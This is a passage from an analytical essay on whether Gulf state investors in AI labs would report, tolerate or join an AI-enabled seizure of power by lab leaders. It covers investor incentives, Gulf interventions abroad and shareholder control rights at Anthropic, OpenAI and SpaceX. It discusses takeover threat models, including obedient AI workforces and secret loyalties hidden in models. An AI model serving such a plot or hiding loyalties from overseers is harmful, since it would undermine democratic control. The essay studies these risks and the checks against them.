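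Verdict, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic was in talks with QIA over a funding round that could value the company at $170 billion, and both QIA and MGX became shareholders. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasted the company's warnings about authoritarian AI with its Emirati shareholder. Anthropic declined to comment for the article.

### Influence through the next round

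Amodei wanted any Gulf investment to be "purely financial" and narrow in scope, so that the investors gained no leverage over Anthropic. He didn't think this would fully work. In the passages Kurko quotes, he warned that the implicit promise of future investment could give investors "some soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might struggle to get the largest investments without agreeing to some of those requests.

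This kind of influence requires no vote, board seat or contract. A lab commits to years of spending on chips and data centres, and its executives come to count on certain existing investors to put in more money the next time it sells shares. They start to avoid decisions that those investors would dislike. The investors may never have to ask for anything, so an outsider looking at their formal rights would see no influence.

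Mubadala's dealings with General Electric (GE) may be an early example. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6% of GE and intended to become one of its ten largest shareholders. The next year the two set up a joint finance company with equal commitments of capital, which supporters described as a cornerstone of Abu Dhabi's plan to develop its financial sector. Bortolotti and colleagues interpret the venture as something GE gave in return for Mubadala's capital, at the expense of GE's other shareholders. GE may simply have wanted a partner in the Gulf. But if their interpretation is right, a stake of well under 1% and the prospect of a larger one were enough to win a favour from one of America's largest companies.

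The investor also wants to be in the next round, which could keep it quiet. A lab with more offers of money than it needs can choose its investors, and it is unlikely to choose one that has accused its founder of a crime. Exclusion can be expensive. Anthropic's valuation rose from the $170 billion discussed in 2025 to the $965 billion that The National reported in May 2026. New money accounts for part of that rise, but an investor shut out in 2025 would still have missed a very large gain. It might also lose business connected with the shares, such as data centre contracts, or access to the lab's models. Internet records reviewed by The Intercept suggest that both MGX and G42 have set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools.

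Whether the lab or the investor holds back depends on which needs the other more. OpenAI had trouble raising money in the autumn of 2026, so MGX and SoftBank could ask it awkward questions fairly safely. Since its listing, Anthropic can do without any one fund. But the listing also weakens its threat to exclude an investor, because MGX can now buy Anthropic's shares on the market without the founders' consent. That threat is therefore strongest at a private lab that many investors want to back, as Anthropic was until November 2026.

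Amodei's safeguard of purely financial terms makes it harder for an authoritarian government to steer Anthropic, but it also leaves that government's fund with little information about Anthropic's leaders and little power to restrain them. According to The Intercept, MGX's influence is probably limited. That is reassuring if the danger comes from Abu Dhabi, but it would mean one fewer check on Anthropic's leaders if the danger came from inside the lab.

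### Late discovery

A fund that discovers a plot late has more reason to keep quiet. In the earlier example, a fund with $20 billion in each of three labs needed about $107 billion from the winners to make a seizure worthwhile. But once a plot is under way, the fund can only report it or stay silent.

Suppose that reporting stops the plot and destroys the value of the guilty lab. The fund keeps the $40 billion it has in the other two. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the plotters win, make the rival labs worthless and leave the fund with an amount G. Otherwise they fail, and the fund keeps the same $40 billion. In billions of dollars, silence is worth

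0.3 × G + 0.7 × 40,

which is more than 40 whenever G is more than 40. The chance of success makes no difference to this threshold, because the fund ends up with $40 billion whenever the plot fails, whoever stops it. A fund that would have wanted $107 billion before the plot began might therefore keep quiet for a little over $40 billion once it was under way.

The threshold rises if silence is risky. Suppose that after a failed plot, investigators find out that the fund knew, and that lawsuits, fines or frozen assets cost it a further $20 billion. Silence is then worth 0.3 × G + 0.7 × 20, and it pays only if G is above about $87 billion. More generally, if the fund keeps R after reporting, exposed silence costs it C and the plot's chance of success is p, the threshold is

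G = R + C × (1 − p)/p.

**What the winners would have to leave a silent fund, with $20 billion in each lab it holds**

| Chance of success | Three labs, no penalty for silence | Three labs, $20bn penalty | Plotters' lab only, $20bn penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40bn | $220bn | $180bn |
| 30% | $40bn | $87bn | $47bn |
| 60% | $40bn | $53bn | $13bn |
| 90% | $40bn | $42bn | $2bn |

A penalty for staying silent is a strong deterent when the plot is likely to fail, but hardly deters at all when the plot is likely to succeed. The penalty must also be likely to be imposed. If investigators had only an even chance of proving that the fund knew, the threshold in the 30% case would fall from $87 billion to about $63 billion. An investor that holds only the plotters' lab, as SoftBank or Humain might, has the least reason to speak, because reporting would wipe out its whole stake in the frontier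 labs.

The winners probably would not leave a silent fund with $40 billion. The fund would have made no bargain with them, and they might not know that it had kept their secret. It would have only its shares in their lab, which would need to more than double in value to make up for losing its stakes in the other two labs. The shares might well rise that much if the lab's leaders controlled the American state, but those leaders could then ignore their shareholders. To be confident of a reward, the fund would have to tell the plotters what it knew and ask for something in return, which would come close to joining them.

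Other assumptions in the example favour reporting. A report might not stop the plot, and plotters who won anyway would have a reason to punish the fund. If a report had only an even chance of working, and plotters who won despite it left the fund with nothing, the threshold without a penalty would drop from $40 billion to $20 billion. The plotters might also give up before anyone else noticed. In that case a silent fund would keep all three stakes, while a fund that had reported would have lost $20 billion.

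In practice the fund would probably suspect a plot without having proof. Suppose it thinks a plot is 10% likely, and that a false accusation would cost it $5 billion in future rounds. Even if it expects nothing from victorious plotters, reporting a real plot leaves it with $40 billion, only $12 billion more than the $28 billion it could expect from silence. A 10% chance of gaining $12 billion is worth $1.2 billion, and a 90% chance of losing $5 billion costs $4.5 billion, so the fund stays quiet. It would need to be about 29% sure before reporting paid, or about 16% sure if exposed silence carried the $20 billion penalty. A confidential channel to the authorities would change this calculation, because a fund that could pass on a doubt without the lab finding out would risk much less.

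The fund could also hope that another investor would report a plot first. Amazon and Alphabet own far more of Anthropic than MGX does, and as American companies they could go to the authorities without seeming to meddle in another country's politics. If one of them did, MGX would benefit without making an enemy of the lab. But Amazon and Alphabet might reason similarly about MGX, whose chairman has an intelligence service to consult, and each could wait for the others until it was too late to stop the plot.

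## The case that they would join

A diversified fund would need a very large payment to gain from a plot, about $107 billion in the earlier example. But a government can also accept rewards that never appear in a fund's accounts, such as weapons, protection or early use of a new AI system.

Nobody seems to have made the full case that a Gulf state would accept such a reward. Its parts come from reporting and US senators' documents on Emirati deals, from what the Gulf monarchies did in power struggles in Egypt, Libya and Sudan, and from an economic study of CIA-backed coups.

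### What a state could want

A Gulf government's access to the best AI depends on what Washington permits and what the labs choose to sell. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have capped the UAE's imports of advanced chips, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats. In July 2026 the UAE gained licence-free access to sensitive American technology, which a later administration could revoke.

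Something similar has already happened with weapons. The UAE had a signed deal for up to 50 F-35 fighters and 18 Reaper drones on 20 January 2021, the day Trump's first term ended. The Biden administration put the sale under review, and the sale was still unfinished in May 2022, according to *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, a paper for the American Congress (Katzman 2022). A ruler who faced no elections could offer the chips and the aircraft permanently, though Abu Dhabi would have to trust him to keep his word.

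AI that replaces soldiers and officials would be especially valuable to a small monarchy. Katzman puts the UAE's population at nearly 10 million, 90% of them expatriates, so its rulers can recruit trusted officers and analysts from only about a million citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a loyal AI workforce as a danger to democracy, but a ruling family unsure whether its army would obey in a crisis might see it as a benefit.

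The UAE is also reportedly interested in surveillance. Senate Banking Democrats cite reporting that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as a tool for the Emirati government to track users' movements and conversations. The app's makers denied this.

A government might also join out of fear. If it expected a ruler with far superior AI to win no matter what it did, it might prefer to be an ally.

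Suppose a government's help wouldn't change the plot's chance of success, p. Let W be the extra reward that the winners would give a helper over a bystander, and L the helper's loss if the plot failed. Helping pays if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × L, or

W > L × (1 − p)/p.

Investors in the UAE held $333 billion of American securities in the Treasury survey. If a failed plot cost the country all of that, the extra reward for joining would have to exceed $777 billion for a plot with a 30% chance of success, $222 billion at 60% and $37 billion at 90%. The assumed loss is severe, since much of the money may belong to private investors. But the required reward falls as the chance of success rises whatever the size of the loss, so a government that can't affect the outcome should wait to join until the plotters have almost won.

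If a government's help did improve the plotters' odds, its decision would also depend on whom it wanted in power. A government that preferred the existing American government would be helping to bring about something it didn't want. Joining early therefore makes most sense for a government that wants the plotters to win and thinks its help could be decisive.

### What a state could supply

**What a Gulf government could give plotters, and when**

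| Help | When it would matter most | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Money outside public markets | Preparation | Pay for a lab that kept its best system off the market |
| Land and electricity | Preparation, years ahead | House data centres outside the United States |
| Compute | Preparation and the attempt itself | Keep the plotters' AI running if American sites shut down |
| Diplomatic recognition | The first days and weeks after a seizure | Support the new rulers' claim to be the lawful government |
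| Refuge | Before the attempt, as a promise, and after a failure | Reduce what the plotters stood to lose |

Private money is useful to plotters because it attracts fewer questions. A listed lab that withheld its best model would have to explain the missing revenue to the market every quarter, but a private lab's state-backed investor could cover the shortfall without asking why. MGX could not do this alone for long. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* describes a fund whose yearly budget is less than a tenth of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in one round, though the government behind MGX has far more money.

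Gulf states could offer recognition and refuge with almost no preparation, whereas land, electricity and compute take years to arrange. Saudi Arabia's king congratulated Egypt's interim president within hours of the 2013 coup. Saudi Arabia took in Tunisia's ousted president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in 2011, and the UAE took in Afghanistan's, Ashraf Ghani, in 2021. Sheltering foreign plotters wanted by American prosecutors would be much riskier than sheltering either man. SoftBank could contribute only money and some computing capacity.

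### Investment as state policy

Both large Gulf economies have published national AI strategies. The UAE announced in 2017 that it intended to be a world leader in AI by 2031, and appointed an AI minister. In its 2020 strategy, Saudi Arabia aimed for a place among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 and for about $20 billion of investment. These are economic plans, and many governments have similar ones.

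MGX has a closer connection to state policy. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Abu Dhabi decided it needed a dedicated investment vehicle, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The Circuit writes that the fund expects to help the UAE turn its oil wealth into global technological influence. That influence could mean only a say in technical standards and priority access to chips.

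The clearest link is MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, which buys American chips, and has long been an intermediary with Washington. He told Trump at the White House about the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). He can therefore weigh an investment, a chip order and a diplomatic request together. Senate Banking Committee Democrats describe him as MGX's owner, but The Circuit calls the fund emirate-owned. If The Circuit is right, his brother, the UAE's president, could presumably overrule him.

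### World Liberty Financial, Binance and TikTok

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with his envoy Steve Witkoff and Witkoff's sons. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the transaction. The two men who signed for the buyer also held top positions at G42. Senate Banking Democrats, relying largely on the *Journal*, say at least $187 million went to Trump family entities at the start and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. They also say that Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

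Tahnoon's side doesn't dispute the purchase. A person familiar with it said that the sheikh and his team had reviewed World Liberty's plans for months before he and a few co-investors invested, according to a copy of the *Journal*'s story on the blog Message of Wisdom (2026). The person also said that the money did not come from G42 and that nobody discussed the investment with Trump. Trump told reporters "I don't know about it" and said that his sons were handling the business, Bloomberg reported in *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

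The more serious allegation is that the purchase influenced American policy. Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions made after the deal that helped the UAE, including arms sales, a faster review of foreign investments and permission for G42 to buy 35,000 advanced chips, and write that these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. World Liberty calls any link to the chip decisions "100% false", and the White House denies any connection or conflict of interest.

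The evidence for a bargain is mostly timing. CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal* reports that an investigation of the chip and crypto deals found no explicit quid pro quo. Under Secretary Kessler, who oversees export controls, testified that he had not discussed restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family, according to a letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office. The approval for G42 also covered a Saudi company, Humain, so approval apparently did not require a stake in World Liberty.

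In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called the timing of the licence-free access of July 2026 alarming because it followed the World Liberty investment. But here too there is a rival explanation. One of the reports she cites, again from the *Journal*, presents chips for the UAE as a reward for supporting the American war in Iran.

The dispute reached the courts in October 2026, when a shareholder in Circle, another cryptocurrency company, sued Trump and World Liberty, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). He alleges a breach of the constitutional ban on officials taking payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it didn't authorise the suit.

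In a separate deal in March 2025, MGX itself agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In May, World Liberty announced that the payment would be in USD1, its new stablecoin, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025). A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, here one dollar. The issuer holds the buyers' dollars in reserve and keeps the interest. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg calculation that a 4% yield on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family. The deal also raised the total value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion.

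World Liberty told two senators that without USD1 the parties would probably have settled in UAE dirhams, and that the deal had therefore strengthened the dollar. Warren and Merkley (2025) responded by asking MGX why it had chosen an untested currency, and whether it was trying to win favour with the president. MGX could have paid for its Binance stake without enriching anyone in Washington, so a political motive is plausible, but neither letter proves one.

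In January 2026 MGX acquired 15% of TikTok's American business. A 2024 law had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the business or face a ban. Five Democratic senators called the price a bargain in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The sale needed the government's approval, so MGX had reason to want good relations with the White House. TikTok reaches so many Americans that it could help plotters shape public opinion, although a 15% stake would not by itself let MGX decide what users see.

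Even if every allegation were true, these deals would show an attempt to win favour with a lawfully elected president, not support for an unlawful seizure of power. The World Liberty contract also came after the election had been decided. The deals support the case that the investors would join mainly because they show that the official who chairs MGX was willing to put a large sum into the private business of a powerful man's family, and he could do the same for a lab leader.

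### Egypt, Libya and Sudan

Gulf governments have supported men who took or tried to take power by force. On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood elected a year earlier. On 9 July Saudi Arabia promised the new authorities $5 billion and the UAE $3 billion, and Kuwait added $4 billion the next day. The $12 billion, in grants, central bank deposits and fuel, was about eight times what Egypt received from the United States in a year. When Western governments considered cutting their aid, Saudi Arabia's foreign minister said Arab states would make up the difference.

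That money came after the army had taken power, but the UAE may have been involved earlier. Recordings leaked in 2015 appear to show Egyptian officers discussing Emirati money for Tamarod, the movement that organised protests against Morsi. If the recordings are genuine, Abu Dhabi was helping to create the conditions for the coup.

Gulf support for Egypt's rulers later also came through a sovereign wealth fund. In 2024, when Egypt was severely short of foreign currency, Abu Dhabi's ADQ, then chaired by Tahnoon, agreed to a $35 billion package, mostly for the right to develop a stretch of the Mediterranean coast. The fund may still make a profit, but the deal also rescued a friendly government.

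In Libya the UAE supported Khalifa Haftar, an eastern commander who attacked the UN-recognised government in Tripoli in April 2019. UN experts monitoring the arms embargo had reported in 2017 that the UAE supplied his forces with attack helicopters and armoured vehicles and developed an air base in the east. In 2019 they named the UAE, Jordan and Turkey as regular suppliers of weapons to the warring sides. The UAE has denied breaching the embargo. Haftar's offensive collapsed in June 2020, after Turkey intervened to support the government.

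The evidence on Sudan is more disputed. Its army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. In January 2024 a UN panel said there were credible allegations that the UAE was sending the RSF weapons through an airport in eastern Chad. The UAE denies arming either side and says its flights carried humanitarian aid. Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the accusation was true.

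Egypt fits the earlier calculation, in which a cautious government waits until the result is nearly certain. Libya does not, and neither does Sudan if the allegations are right, because the UAE backed a side in each while the fighting was still undecided. It also faced few consequences. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned several UAE-based companies over their links to the RSF, but that May it approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE, over the objections of members of Congress who cited Sudan. After that, the UAE might underestimate the consequences of backing a failed plot in America.

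These cases also show how divided the Gulf states are. Qatar had given or lent Morsi's government roughly $8 billion, and Egypt returned $2 billion of it soon after the coup. Qatar favoured Haftar's opponents in Libya. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt imposed an embargo on Qatar from 2017 to 2021. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have since fallen out as well. In December 2025, Saudi aircraft struck a shipment in Yemen that Saudi Arabia said contained Emirati weapons for southern separatists. The UAE denied this.

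A lab leader who made a pact with Abu Dhabi could therefore expect Qatar or Saudi Arabia to tell the US government if they heard of it. But a rival might also approach the plotters itself, fearing that its neighbour would otherwise be the only Gulf state with a friend in power. This could happen at two labs, since MGX and QIA both own shares in Anthropic and in the company that now owns xAI.

### Share prices and secret coups

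Investors have profited from plans to overthrow governments. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied operations against governments in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile between 1952 and 1973. They chose cases in which the government had taken property from a listed foreign company and declassified papers dated the secret decisions. They found 22 occasions when American, British or Belgian officials approved, funded or cancelled an operation, or when the killing of Congo's Patrice Lumumba was still secret.

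For each one they measured how far the companies' shares moved beyond what general market factors would predict, then adjusted for exposure, meaning the value of the lost property as a share of the company's market value. Within four days of a secret approval, the shares of a company with 100% exposure would have risen by 9.4% (standard error 2.7 percentage points). Average exposure was only 17.9%, so the typical company gained about 1.6%. When officials secretly called off an operation, the shares of a fully exposed company would have fallen by 11.7%.

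Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days, and similar companies with no property at stake showed no such rise. The four-day effect varied by country. It was 22.7% in Congo, 16.5% in Guatemala and 7.4% in Iran, but small and statistically insignificant in Chile. There was no effect in Cuba, perhaps because newspapers had already exposed much of the planning or because traders expected the coup to fail. Across the four successful coups, about three-quarters of the total gain came from the secret decisions and the rest from the coups themselves.

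Somebody who knew the secret was apparently buying shares, though Dube and colleagues couldn't identify the traders. ITT, an American telecommunications company, went further and offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Chile's government. Kermit Roosevelt, a CIA officer, alleged that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had proposed the first plan for the coup in Iran. The British government owned most of Anglo-Iranian, so if he was right, a state-backed company helped start a plot that served both its shareholders and its government.

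This is good evidence that investors will profit from an unlawful change of government and keep quiet about it, but weaker evidence that Gulf funds would join one in America. The companies in the study had little fear of punishment, because their own governments or close allies were planning the coups. They were also trying to recover property they had already lost, whereas a Gulf fund still has its American property and could lose it. The gains were also too small to persuade a diversified fund. The largest total gain was 77%, for a fully exposed company in Guatemala. That would raise a $20 billion stake to about $35 billion, but the earlier example required $107 billion, so political rewards would have to make up the difference.

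### A plot against their own protector

The main objection to this case is that Egypt, Libya and Sudan are weaker than the United States and do not protect the Gulf. The UAE hosted about 3,500 American military personnel in 2022 and buys American missile defences and combat aircraft, according to Katzman. Abu Dhabi risked money and influence in Libya when it backed Haftar. But if a plot in Washington failed and investigators traced its support to Abu Dhabi, the UAE could lose its main defence against Iran.

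The men the Gulf states backed also differed from a lab leader. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi commanded Egypt's army, and Haftar and Dagalo had their own forces, whereas a lab leader has no soldiers. In Egypt and Libya, the opponents of these men included Islamist movements that Abu Dhabi considers a threat to its own rule. The American government, which a lab leader would be trying to displace, poses no such threat to the UAE.

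In the United States, the UAE has tried to influence whoever is in office. Quincy Institute's *The Emirati Lobby in America* cites a 2022 *Washington Post* report that American intelligence officials had described both legal and illegal Emirati attempts to steer foreign policy. This interference was meant to get more favorable decisions from the existing government. The approach seems to be working, since that government has given the UAE much of the technology it asked for. To recruit Abu Dhabi for a power grab, a lab leader would have to offer something it valued enough to risk what it already has.

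The objection is much weaker if the American government, which protects the Gulf states, is on the plotters' side. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and a lab leader might work with a president who meant to stay in office unlawfully. A Gulf government could then supply money and compute at the American government's request, and might not think it was joining a plot.

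## What their shares let them decide or block

An investor can restrain a lab's leaders from inside the company only with the control rights that come with its shares or contracts. The rights of Anthropic's investors are the easiest to examine because the company had to describe them in its listing prospectus. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, and at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, almost everything depends on Elon Musk.

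### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Three of them give no claim on the company's profits and exist to allocate power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

**Anthropic's share classes after its listing**

| Class | Holder | What it decides | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, financial investors and the founders | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
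| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

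General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders keep their 50.1% as long as the Class F share exists, because its weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. Any four can usually decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, although some decisions need a larger majority.

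Shares with unequal voting rights are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little financial reason to insist on a say.

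### What a 2% holding is worth

A fund that owned 2% of the Class A shares would have about 1% of the general vote, because all Class A holders together have 49.9%. Even if every other Class A holder voted with it, they would lose to the founders by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

A fund that owns 2% of the whole company has slightly more voting power, because Class N shares don't vote. Amazon, Alphabet and the Public Benefit Fund together own about a third of Anthropic. If all of that is Class N, Class A makes up the other two-thirds, so 2% of the company is 3% of Class A, or 1.5% of the general vote. MGX probably owns 1% to 5% of the company, which on the same assumptions would give it 0.7% to 3.7% of the general vote.

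The founders also hold Class A shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at about 10% of the company, which would be about 15% of Class A. If all seven voted together, they would have about 58% of the general vote.

A fund's votes could matter if the founders disagreed. When no majority of them agrees, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The fund with 2% of Class A would then have 2% of the general vote, twice its usual weight. Each founder also personally owns about 2% of Class A, so if three founders opposed three others and the seventh abstained, the fund's shares would count for about as much as any one founder's.

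A power grab might well divide the founders, but its leaders would not need to put it to a shareholder vote. Executives decide what to train, whom to dismiss and which model to keep off the market, and the board supervises them. At most, the fund could help elect a minority of the directors.

### Who could remove Anthropic's leaders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over Anthropic's executives than any investor does. It has no authority over daily business and can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But it can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss him. One of the trust's five seats is vacant, and the other four are held by people who don't represent investors: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the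 Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on security.

Before the listing, investors elected one director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-seat board on which the trust elected four directors, common shareholders elected two, and holders of voting preferred stock, the kind private investors usually buy, elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain matters listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust and Founder LLC can now elect every director between them. An investor could join the board only if one of them chose it.

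The trust is also better informed than a shareholder. According to loops, the charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Plotters who needed to move a model outside the company would have to break that rule or alert the trustees, though they might avoid both if they kept the model in-house.

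Outside investors once had a check on the trustees. Lawyers who helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that treated the investors' power to end the trust as a key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

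The listing appears to have given this power to others. thezvi, a newsletter writer who worked through the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees vote through Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Needing their support is a real obstacle for the founders while Anthropic has thousands of employees. It might be a much smaller one if executives replaced most of them with obedient AI, as in the scenario Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. That would depend on whether former employees kept their votes.

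A sunset clause can end the founders' majority. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A holders would therefore wait at least 540 days in all, about a year and a half, before they controlled the general vote. Even then, the trust would keep its majority of the board. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year. thezvi expects the sunset to come well after when Anthropic expects transformative AI.

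### OpenAI

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's business under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The Foundation owned only about a quarter of the shares then, but it appoints all the directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can order the company to hold back a model.

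A fund with 2% of OpenAI therefore has no vote in choosing the board. Neither does SoftBank, although its $30 billion commitment of February 2026 alone would come to about 3.5% of the company at the March valuation. Shareholders may still vote on a merger or some changes to the company's charter. If votes follow shares, a 2% holder would have 2% of the vote on those decisions, about twice the weight of 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares. But such votes are occasional, and lab leaders planning a power grab could easily avoid them.

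The Foundation could dismiss executives who attempted a power grab if its own directors were independent of them. But at the time of the restructuring, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same board members, including Sam Altman. The attorneys general are also a check, because they can enforce the terms they agreed to.

A large investor in a private company can also negotiate rights in its contract. These commonly include regular financial reports, the option to invest in later rounds and a veto over changes that would harm its class of shares. A veto over research or the use of models would be unusual. SoftBank or MGX may have negotiated more than the standard terms, perhaps including the right to send an observer to board meetings, but neither has announced such a right.

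These terms could change when OpenAI goes public. A critic quoted in Fortune thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Investors might then gain votes that the Foundation now holds. The new rights could equally go to Altman or other executives, as similar rights did to Anthropic's founders, and investors would then have another group to outvote.

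### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Before the listing and the merger with xAI, he held more than three-quarters of the votes and less than half of the shares, according to filings with the Federal Communications Commission. Both events have since changed the number of shares.

Suppose Musk owns 40% of SpaceX and has 75% of the votes. The other shareholders own 60% and share the remaining 25% of the votes, so a fund with 2% of the company would have about 0.8% of the votes (2/60 × 25%). Humain's $3 billion investment, not counting any gain in value, would be 0.17% of SpaceX at the $1.77 trillion valuation sought in the listing, and would carry about 0.07% of the votes.

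These percentages are close to Anthropic's, but it matters more that Musk does not have six co-founders to persuade and that no trust or foundation can replace the board against his wishes. Shareholders with a quarter of the votes could not pass anything he opposed. Any contractual rights QIA, Humain and MGX obtained from xAI probably ended when their holdings became SpaceX shares, since a listed company rarely keeps such terms for small shareholders.

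**What a state-backed investor with a small stake can do at each lab**

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX, owner of xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 2% of Class A gives about 1% of general votes | No vote for directors; perhaps a vote on mergers and charter changes | About 0.8% for a 2% stake in the illustration |
| Board seats | None reserved for investors | The Foundation appoints every director | None without Musk's support |
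| Vetoes | None over ordinary business | Depends on private contracts; probably narrow | None likely |
| Information | What any listed company must publish | Probably accounts, under private contracts | What any listed company must publish |
| Freedom to sell | On the market, after any lock-up | Usually only with the company's consent | On the market, after any lock-up |

A lock-up is a promise by existing shareholders not to sell for a period after a listing, often about six months. Until its listing, Anthropic treated any transfer of its shares without its approval as void, so MGX is now freer to sell its stake. It has no more power to influence the company while it remains a shareholder.

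### American limits on foreign state investors

A Gulf fund that wanted stronger rights would also have to consider CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The Treasury secretary chairs this group of government departments, which can restrict or block foreign stakes on national security grounds. It has long had authority over deals that give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law extended this to some minority stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. There is no minimum size. A minority stake in such a business comes under review if the investor gets any of the following:

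- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place or the right to nominate someone to either;
- a part, other than by voting its shares, in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

SpaceX clearly falls under the law, because the government restricts exports of rocket technology. Anthropic and OpenAI probably do too, depending on which of their technologies are subject to export controls and what personal data they hold.

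The law focuses on access because a small shareholder can do as much damage with a secret as a large shareholder can. An engineer's explanation of how a model works could help a foreign intelligence service whether its government owned 1% of the company or 20%. A director sees confidential plans and can question managers about them, and an observer without a vote hears what the directors hear.

Financial performance doesn't count as technical information under these rules, so a fund can study a lab's revenue and spending without triggering a review. To look for a secret loyalty in a model, it would need the lab's training records, test results and perhaps the model itself. Asking for any of these could bring the whole investment before the committee. Besides keeping Abu Dhabi from steering a lab, the rules therefore deter it from checking whether the lab's leaders are plotting a power grab.

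A filing is mandatory in some cases, including when an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government buys 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business. No known Gulf stake comes near 25%. Most other filings are voluntary, but the committee can examine a completed deal that nobody reported, and the president can order the investor to sell. Gaining new rights over an existing holding can count as a new transaction, so a fund that became suspicious and asked for a board observer would have to explain the request to the committee or risk having to explain it later.

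The process is also too slow for an emergency. The committee has 30 days to assess a short filing. A full review takes up to 45 days, an investigation can add another 45, and the president then has 15 days to decide. That is up to 105 days, not counting preparation or extensions.

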